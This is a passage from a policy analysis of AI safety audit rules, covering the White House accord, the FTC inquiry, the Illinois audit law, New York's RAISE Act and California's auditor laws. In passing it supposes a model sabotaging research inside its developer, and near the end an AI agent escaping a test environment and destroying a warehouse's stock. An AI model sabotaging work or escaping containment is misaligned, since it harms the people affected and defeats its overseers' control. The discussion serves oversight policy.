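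Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would gain business from rules that favored accredited firms, while nonprofit evaluators without accreditation might lose some. Anyone can still check Desai's main criticism, that the definitions are missing, by reading the one-page text. Schellman's commercial interest matters more for the proposed remedy. Accreditation could show that a firm follows proper procedures without showing that it can find a hidden fault in a frontier model. Desai partly concedes this, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

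### Criteria from accountants, or from the companies

Desai cites one attempt to supply criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC, the AI insurer that helped fund AVERI, have announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as confidentiality and privacy. AIUC-1 certification involves technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter.

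The offering would remedy some of the accord's defects. It has written criteria, it ends in an opinion or a certificate, and its quarterly tests limit how out of date a result can become. It also pairs accountants with technical testers, similar to the mixed teams that Homewood and colleagues recommend.

But it seems better suited to a business that sells AI agents than to a developer training a new frontier model. A customer could learn a lot from it about whether an agent leaks data. It is less likely to reveal whether an unreleased model is sabotaging research inside the company, or whether managers ignored a failed test, and the accord's first commitment covers models in training as well as those in use. AIUC also has mixed incentives. As an insurer, it loses money when it certifies a dangerous product that it also covers, but it owns the standard and presumably wants many companies to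 adopt it.

The signatories could write a definition at their regular meetings, but they would then be setting the rules for their own auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also warns that joint standard-setting could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between developers to "pace" AI development, and an auditor whom the companies jointly excluded might have a similar complaint.

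### Deceptive statements and the Federal Trade Commission

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company makes it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. A statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, suggests that publishing the commitments may have enabled the FTC to punish the companies for breaking them.

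The FTC would have its strongest case against a plain falsehood, such as a signatory advertising its compliance when it had hired no auditor, or telling customers that auditors had examined all its controls when they had examined two filters. Developer A in the example would be harder to pursue if it described its audit accurately, because the accord sets no minimum. The word "independent" might be the weakest point in A's description, since its reviewer profits from selling A's models.

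The FTC was already investigating AI developers when the companies signed the accord, so the inquiry is not an attempt to enforce it. The agency confirmed the inquiry the day after the signing, and *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites reports that it had been under way for months. In mid-October, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) revealed that the agency had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

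According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials. Its lawyers could then compare what a company told customers with what it knew. If a board committee had received an adverse report from an outside reviewer and the company kept advertising its safeguards, that report could become evidence of deception, even if nobody had been obliged to act on it. This possibility gives a cautious company a reason to ask its reviewer to put less in writing.

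The FTC's response is likely to be limited. When it confirmed the inquiry, it had not said whether it had found any violation. For a first deceptive statement, it usually obtains an order to stop and seeks penalties only if the company breaks that order. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the meeting that set the deadlines. He knows what the companies promised, but would have to act against an arrangement that his own task force is trying to make succeed.

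### Boards and investors

The accord obliges only the board committee to respond to an auditor's findings. A director who has received a written warning cannot easily claim ignorance later, and shareholders sometimes sue directors who ignored clear signs of trouble, though such suits are hard to win in American courts. This gives the committee some reason to act, at least on specific, serious findings.

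How much the committee helps depends on who its directors are. The accord requires the committee to be "independent" but doesn't define that word either. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who insist on an expensive fix. The companies also promised only to "aim" for a committee meeting by January 31, which is a weaker commitment than their promise to hire an auditor.

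Investors could press for more. Crowell & Moring note that in 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI. Securities law already covers misleading statements to investors, so a listed company that cited a clean audit in a filing would need to be able to defend that description. Anthropic admitted in a securities filing in November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. But investors mainly want to know about risks to the company's value, and a developer can be profitable while putting outsiders at risk.

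### Federal bills and the case for voluntary action

Federal legislation could supply the missing definition. Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, covers independent verification, transparency and whistleblower protections in one subtitle. The accord has no whistleblower protection. Combining it with independent verification makes sense because auditors often depend on employees who are willing to describe problems.

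Requiring verification would leave open who may do it. Congress could define independence, for instance by barring auditors from owning shares in a developer or selling it other services, and let developers choose any auditor who qualifies. Or it could require auditors to get a license from a public body, which could also remove bad ones. Licensing would deal with incompetence as well as conflicts of interest, but it could leave very few auditors. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes legislation for independent verification organizations, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide.

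The administration has so far preferred to rely on the companies. In June Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order expressly rules out using that process to create a mandatory license or approval for new models, and that any regulation would have to come from Congress. Officials worried that a stricter order would slow American companies in their competition with China. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

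The Cato Institute's commentary argues that rules written in advance can be too rigid for a technology that changes this quickly, whereas companies free to choose an unlicensed auditor can adapt. It adds that outside checks may still reveal a faulty process before anyone is hurt, and that if an accident happens, the audit record could help a court decide whether the company was reckless or honestly missed the risk.

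This argument is strong for test methods, which go out of date within months, but much weaker for conflicts of interest. The danger of an auditor selling other services to its client is old and well understood, and a rule against it would not need rewriting with each new model. The commentary also claims that auditors will assure the public that developers meet the highest standards of care, but a check on whether controls operate "as intended" cannot establish that.

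Supporters of legislation answer that companies can stop honoring voluntary commitments. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the June order but said voluntary frameworks were not enough and the government needs the power to block dangerous releases. Kokotajlo told NPR that only a legal mandate, including rules on how extensive evaluations must be, would correct the imbalance of power between evaluators and developers. A mandate would also apply to companies that never signed the accord, such as Amazon and any new developer.

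Developers might also benefit from clearer rules. The accord does not say whether a positive audit would protect a company from government action, a question the Cato Institute raised in its commentary. In June, the government made Anthropic block foreign users from two models without any agreed test of what counted as a failure, and a clean opinion under the accord would not prevent the government from doing so again.

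Trump said in September that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Tribune's *Trump, tech giants sign self-policing AI pledge*. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at the start of February 2027, just after the deadline for the board committees to meet. Some states have moved faster, with Illinois requiring audits and California setting up a process to approve auditors.

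## Illinois: a compulsory yearly audit

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, nearly three months before the White House accord. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on July 6, 2026. The Act requires each of the largest developers to hire an auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. The auditor's opinion is still largely non-binding, because the Act does not require a developer to respond to the findings if it fails the audit.

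### Who must hire an auditor, and when

The audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that trains such a model but has less revenue does not need an audit, although it must publish a basic report on each new model.

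From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

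The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Most of the Act's other provisions take effect a year earlier. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act, like the accord, sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

### The auditor's qualifications and access

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements, and AI safety has no equivalent. The Act also does not specify whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could write reports with the same wording after doing very different amounts of work.

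The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, this requires the auditor to have hired such experts before, but not to use them on the current audit.

The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. This clause does not mention interviews or direct access to models. An auditor could argue that a proper audit needs both, but a developer could answer that it has to provide only documents. The developer may also require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

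### The report and who sees it

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the explanation for them and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages such conflicts
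- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Illinois report's account of methods and information is especially useful because it should let a customer tell a two-week check of two filters from a five-month audit. Under the accord, the customer may have no way to do so.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

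The audit clause gives state officials no right to see more than the public does. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions as in the public version. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps in a lawsuit.

### What the opinion tests

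The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Besides the framework requirements, that section contains the rules on reports about new models and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to consider a claim like Anthropic's in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", which METR thought understated the acceleration. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them.

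The auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, points out in a Capitol News Illinois story that a developer could follow its whole framework, have the auditor confirm it and still release something risky. The law firm Akerman compares the Act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

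Suppose a developer adopts the framework below and then releases a model that gave useful help with a biological weapon in 12% of test attempts.

| Subject | What the framework promises | What the developer did | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | "We look for signs that a model could give significant help with a weapon" | Ran one two-day test and decided that 12% was not significant | Complied |
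| Safeguards | "We apply safeguards that we consider proportionate" | Kept its existing filters | Complied |
| Outside assessment | "We may ask outside experts for input" | Asked nobody | Complied |
| Review before release | "Senior staff consider the test results" | One senior manager read a summary on release day | Complied |

If the framework had instead promised to hold back any model that helped in more than 5% of attempts until two outside evaluators had tested new safeguards, the same conduct would have led to an adverse opinion. Because a vaguer framework can get a better opinion for the same conduct, developers have a reason to remove specific promises before 2028. Once the framework duty applies, however, they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

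*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a real commitment with similar wording, "we may also solicit external expert input", as one that nobody can meaningfully audit.

A strict auditor could still object that the first promise in the table describes no threshold, since the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But "approaches" is a loose word. New York's current law, by contrast, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. In Illinois, the result may depend on how strict an auditor the developer has chosen.

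In the earlier calculation, a clean opinion from a strict auditor raises the probability that the developer followed its framework from 0.70 to 0.88. But if three-quarters of inadequate safeguards result from a weak framework that the developer followed, the same opinion raises the probability that the safeguards are adequate only from 0.70 to 0.74. These numbers are again illustrative.

### How far the independence clause reaches

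A developer may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The Act does not define "financial interest". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

The clause plainly covers ownership, so Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, could not audit it. The clause sets no minimum stake, so even a small shareholding might disqualify a firm.

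It is harder to say whether the ban covers a consulting partner such as Accenture, which gains when Anthropic does well because of their joint business group. On a narrow reading, a financial interest "in" a company means a stake such as shares or a loan, which a supplier or customer does not have. The Act gives this reading some support by allowing an auditor to be paid "for its services", without limiting these to audit services. On a broad reading, a joint business is a financial interest whatever its legal form. The Act also requires the audit to be "independent", and the Attorney General could argue that a business partner's audit is not. The narrow reading fits the wording of the ban slightly better, but the broad one fits its purpose, and no court has ruled on the question.

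The ban does not seem to cover a developer's competitors. OpenAI gains if customers lose confidence in Anthropic, but that does not give it an interest in Anthropic in the ordinary sense. The clause also does not restrict who else can own the auditor. Meta owns almost half of Scale AI, so Scale could not audit Meta, but Meta's stake would not stop Scale from auditing OpenAI.

A developer's former employees can work on its audit. The ban applies to the party that the developer hires, normally a firm, and the Act imposes no cooling-off period on the firm's staff. An auditor who left the developer last month, or who hopes to work there soon, could lead the audit. The report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved, which would probably include a recent job at the developer but might not include hopes of getting one.

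The Act therefore rules out two of the crudest arrangements, cross-ownership and payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor and negotiates the fee, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The state will charge the large developers a pooled fee to administer the Act, but this fee does not pay for the audits.

### What follows an adverse opinion

An adverse opinion triggers nothing beyond publication, which is required for every audit report. The developer does not have to fix the faults, answer the recommendations or delay a release.

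However, the opinion can lead to a lawsuit. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The same limits apply to skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident and making a misleading statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. The Attorney General would still have to prove the violation, but the auditor would already have described it publicly.

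The Act's ban on misleading statements gives the audit opinion some further force. The ban has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer would find it hard to claim that exception if it kept telling the public that it followed its framework just after receiving an adverse opinion. A clean opinion would help it claim the exception, but the Act does not make a clean opinion a defense against a lawsuit.

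The penalties are small for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2, the second of their four levels, costs $1 million or more, so a developer might pay no more for skipping its first audit than for having one done. Bad publicity and the higher penalty for a repeat violation are probably stronger deterrents.

A developer can also try to avoid an adverse opinion by dismissing an auditor who seems likely to give one and hiring another. No rule prevents this, and the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report. The Act does not require a public notice when an audit begins, so outsiders might never learn of the first auditor. It also sets no penalties for careless auditors and gives no agency the power to disqualify them, a power Gujarat's regulator had.

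Developers may eventually be able to follow a federal standard instead. The state agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least substantially equivalent to the Act, including on independent audits. A developer that declares it will follow a designated standard counts as compliant in Illinois to the extent that it meets that standard, and any breach of the standard violates the Illinois Act. The White House accord would almost certainly not qualify, since it is voluntary and does not define an audit. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the corresponding provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting. The firm adds that the audit duty may leave the Illinois Act more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two laws.

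### The dispute over missing standards

Most of the industry's trade groups opposed the audit clause. Amy Bos of NetChoice, which represents internet companies, called it an "impossible compliance obligation" (Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*).

In its summary of that testimony, NetChoice (2026) argued that there are no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier models. It also called some of the bill's terms vague, including "unreasonable catastrophic risk", a phrase that does not appear in the safety provisions of the final Act. After the bill passed, NetChoice asked the governor in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026) to strike the audit clause if he would not veto the whole bill.

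TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Adam Kovacevich runs the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Amazon. He said in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that the bill would expose sensitive systems to untested auditors under a regime that is "all liability and no standards".

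The critics are right that standards are missing, but "all liability" is an exaggeration, given the capped penalties and the lack of private lawsuits. They also assume that the gap mainly hurts developers. Without firm criteria, an auditor may be unfair to a developer, but an auditor the developer chose and pays is more likely to be too lenient. The public therefore has at least as much reason as the companies to want standards.

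Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told WIRED that it would set a baseline for every leading developer. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction". Her argument supports consistent state laws more than audits, which neither California nor New York required. Both companies already work with outside reviewers, so a compulsory audit may cost them less than a rival that doesn't.

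Anthropic's requests also helped shape the May amendments, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, as did those of the state agency, Secure AI and Senate Republicans. The amendments moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Later objections did not change the audit clause, which is the same in the final Act as in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19. The House passed the bill unanimously, and five senators voted against it.

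In response to critics, the NYU Stern center argues that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that the duty will create demand for expertise, and that checking compliance is a smaller task than judging whether a model is safe. The last point is the most persuasive, but it also shows how little the audit tests. The center wants the state agency to publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, which would help because the Act lets the auditor and the developer decide that.

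### Who will do the work

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column reprinted in an accountants' trade magazine, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out that the Act requires no license and creates no board to admit or discipline auditors. They say the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". Like Homewood and colleagues, they think accounting firms and evaluation labs each lack the other's skills, and they add that many labs have research ties with developers.

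The column overstates the Act's restrictions in claiming that it forbids such ties. A research partnership is not obviously a financial interest, so an evaluator like METR, which takes no fee but accepts free use of developers' models, could probably qualify. Both columnists helped found a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from the profession they call for. Their description of the shortage still matches what Brundage and colleagues found.

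Their historical examples suggest that the shortage need not be permanent. An insurance investigator opened what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were common and buyers had only manufacturers' assurances. Testing methods came first, and a profession developed around them. But an electrical laboratory can test the same product repeatedly, which is harder with an AI model.

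In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Skadden advise developers to consider a trial audit before 2028. A trial could expose faults early and give auditors practice. The Act would not require the developer to publish the result, so the developer could also use a trial to find out which auditor is the most lenient.

### What happened to New York's audit clause

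New York came close to requiring audits first. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have required a yearly independent audit. It also would have required developers to write their safety rules in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. That would have made it much harder for the vague framework in the example to pass an audit. Illinois copied much of the audit clause but doesn't require that level of detail.

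The New York State Senate printed a revised bill on June 3 that kept the audit. The next version, printed on June 9, had no audit clause. Both chambers passed that version on June 12, according to legislative records on Open States, and the governor signed it in December. In March 2026 New York replaced that law with a State Senate bill that also has no audit requirement. The new law requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but they don't have to hire any.

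The text of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed contains no audit requirement, though several published accounts report one. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* and an article in National Law Review both state that the Act as signed required yearly audits. The Capitol News Illinois story on WTOP describes a single audit when a developer first qualifies, and the NYU Stern center writes that New York passed an audit requirement and later removed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly reports that the audit was in the bill as introduced but not in the final law.

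Legislators have since tried to bring audits back. The RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced a bill for yearly third-party verification in May 2026, and the New York State Assembly (2026) received a version in July. Both went to committee. The table compares the July bill with the Illinois Act.

| | Illinois Act | New York bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Any competent party without a financial interest | The same ban on financial stakes at first; only verifiers accredited by the state from 2029 |
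| Vague frameworks | No specific duty to report them | The verifier must say where the framework needs more clarity and detail |
| Later jobs with a developer | No restriction | The state may impose a waiting period |
| Who publishes the summary | The developer | The verifier |
| What officials may see | The redacted report | The unredacted report, on request |

The New York bill would fix several weaknesses in the Illinois Act, especially the state's limited access to the report. But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, and the verifier would still not decide whether the framework is adequate.

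## California: registered auditors and what an audit counts for in court

The Illinois Act requires an audit but largely leaves the developer to judge who is qualified to do it. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. Assembly Bill (AB) 1405 requires auditors to register and sets rules for their independence and reports. Senate Bill (SB) 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor the state has designated as qualified to assess AI systems. SB 813 also governs how much an audit counts in lawsuits over harm from AI.

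### SB 53 and the Carnegie study

Both laws build on SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, it requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they don't have to use any. Only the Attorney General can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

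*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. The researchers argue that developers hold much of the expertise, so the state can trust them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. They see SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since rules written too early may be ineffective, but waiting too long may leave people unprotected. They think a few early choices will matter for years, including which companies the rules cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

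So far California has relied more on trust than on verification. The state receives documents and incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue over a false one, but someone must first discover that it is false. The study acknowledges that California needs more capacity to assess AI. It is also right to treat the level of detail in frameworks as an early decision, because a verifier can do little with a vague promise. Several contributors have ties to the organizations involved. Conrad Stosz works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the study's advisory group now works at OpenAI.

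### The rules for registered auditors

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", which checks the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the law reaches beyond frontier developers to audits under any California statute. A check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would seem to qualify, but a test of a model's hacking skills for a system card probably would not. Much of the outside work at Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore continue without registration.

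The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars an auditor from conducting a covered audit if it has any financial, business or employment tie or other such interest that a reasonable observer would consider likely to compromise its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count. This is much broader than the Illinois ban on a financial interest in the other party. The California ban would probably stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic, given their joint business group. It could also stop one developer from auditing another, since a competitor's business interests can impair its objectivity as easily as a partner's.

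Auditors may not evaluate their own work. If Goodfire helped OpenAI correct a training run, for example, it could not later conduct a covered audit of its own corrections.

The rules on changing jobs are weaker. An auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit. A firm may not assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months if that person had a material role in the subject of the audit. Someone who left the developer's security team last month could therefore audit its tests for biological weapons risks. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. Legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor can sign a clean opinion and start job talks with the developer a few days later. In such a small field, a long ban would reduce the number of experts willing to become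 auditors, because it would close off the best-paid jobs for a year, but a shorter ban would have been better than none.

The auditor's report must cover:

- the scope, the results and the evidence for them
- suggested remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the developer followed its own safety standards, as far as these are within the scope
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in its access.

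The last item is valuable because an auditor in SecureBio's position, with four days for a five-day test, would have to record any material gap this left. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405, unlike the Illinois Act, does not require anyone to publish it.

The Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, may investigate complaints, remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer cases to the Attorney General. The law does not provide for routine inspections or backchecks. A developer that receives a lenient opinion has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the report, so complaints will mostly have to come from the auditor's staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are treated as meeting the rules on independence and report contents, and the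 state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

### The voluntary tier

The enacted text of SB 813, given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to set criteria for designating IVOs, covering their methods, staff expertise, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the developer's control. The developer may choose and pay the IVO, at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and legislators on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but not on what it found at any developer.

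The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know how models fail, but their employers would help write the criteria for their own auditors.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, says the voluntary design is a strength because it keeps the system flexible. In a letter to AB 1405's author, Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment group, supported both bills as complementary. BSA, a software industry group, opposed SB 813, arguing that policymakers should decide where verification is necessary before regulating the organizations that might do it. BSA also warned that people might come to expect an IVO even where other safeguards would work better, and it wanted stronger provisions on auditors' competence.

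The complaint about competence is reasonable, since SB 813 leaves most of the detail to the agency. The argument about timing is less convincing, because Illinois has already decided that audits are necessary, and its developers now have to find auditors for 2028 in a profession that barely exists. California's registry could help them.

### Deadlines and the November recommendations

AB 1405 gives the agency until January 1, 2029 to open the registry, and SB 813 gives it until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for IVOs. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom brought both dates forward in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which sets May 1, 2027 for the IVO criteria and December 1, 2027 for the registry. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives the registry date as May 1 in one place and December 1 in another, but the order's text supports only December 1. The order does not change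 the date from which auditors must be registered to conduct covered audits, which remains January 1, 2029, so registration will be optional for 13 months.

The order also directed the agency to report by November 16 on several tougher measures. One would require every large frontier developer to have IVOs in its labs for periodic audits. Another would require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file.

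The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends compulsory verification. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor's list of the main proposals does not mention requiring IVOs on site. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a similar idea, in which licensed IVOs would assess developers continuously, with sufficient access to their models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. Illinois's audit clause does not give officials a right to unredacted findings. But an IVO with continuous access to models could learn less than METR's team inside Anthropic, which can also talk to staff and use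 internal systems.

The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, as Gujarat did. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Having the state assign auditors would reduce that pressure. A proposed surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, which would fund the public computing project CalCompute, might work against this because it would widen the price gap between thorough and quick audits.

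None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said in late November his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the recommendations in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

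### How the lawsuit rule became weaker

In March 2025, Senator McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep records, with a plan for private bodies designated by the Attorney General to certify AI models. A developer sued over injury or property damage would have had a defense if one of these bodies had certified the model. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described it as civil immunity.

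By May 2025 the bill offered less. Certification would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The presumption would have had a limited effect, because a person who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It would have most hurt plaintiffs who could not discover what had gone wrong and had to ask the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself.

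A January 2026 version of SB 813 dropped the presumption and would have created a state commission to designate IVOs. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, one of AVERI's funders, as the bill's source. A later draft would have required the commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California State Assembly's *SB 813*. The final law contains neither the commission nor the two standards. Its only provision on lawsuits is that an audit performed under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" an action over harm.

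The case for stronger protection is that audits are voluntary, cost money and may expose faults, so a developer is more likely to commission one if it brings a predictable benefit in court.

The case against it is stronger. A private body chosen and paid by the developer could have decided whether an injured person received compensation. Developers would have looked for the easiest certifier, as Gujarat's factories looked for lenient auditors, and with much more money at stake. A larger legal reward for a clean opinion would put more upward pressure on the false clean rate, which would make the reward harder to justify.

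### What "relevant" means in practice

California courts generally admit relevant evidence, which the state's Evidence Code defines as evidence with any tendency to prove or disprove a disputed fact that matters to the case. In terms of the earlier calculation, an opinion is relevant if the auditor's likelihood of giving it depended on whether the claim was sound. Many audits would have passed this test without SB 813. The new rule mainly makes it harder for the other side to argue that the jury should not hear about the audit at all.

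Under the rule, no audit qualifies until the agency has identified a standard. The ban on hearsay still applies, so a developer that wants the jury to believe the auditor's conclusions may have to call the auditor as a witness. The plaintiff's lawyer can then ask what the auditor skipped, and should have plenty of material for those questions because AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least 10 years.

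The law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the exact meaning is unclear. The rule, however, covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result. A plaintiff can use an adverse opinion to show that the developer knew about a danger, and a jury may award punitive damages if it finds that the developer consciously disregarded other people's safety.

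### A clean opinion in two lawsuits

Suppose that in 2028 an IVO examines a developer's controls for keeping AI agents inside test environments and gives a clean opinion. A month later, an agent escapes from a test, breaks into a food warehouse's systems and turns off the refrigeration, spoiling $8 million of stock. The warehouse sues for negligence. AB 316, a 2025 California law, bars the developer from arguing in its defense that the AI acted on its own.

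The table shows what a jury should believe if it starts with a probability of 0.70 that the controls were sound and thinks unsound controls make such an accident five times as likely. The strict and lax auditors have the same false clean rates as in the first illustration, 30% and 90%.

| What the jury knows | Probability that the controls were sound |
|---|---|
| The accident happened, with no audit | 0.32 |
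| The accident happened after a lax auditor's clean opinion | 0.33 |
| The accident happened after a strict auditor's clean opinion | 0.60 |
| The accident happened after a strict auditor's adverse opinion | 0.03 |

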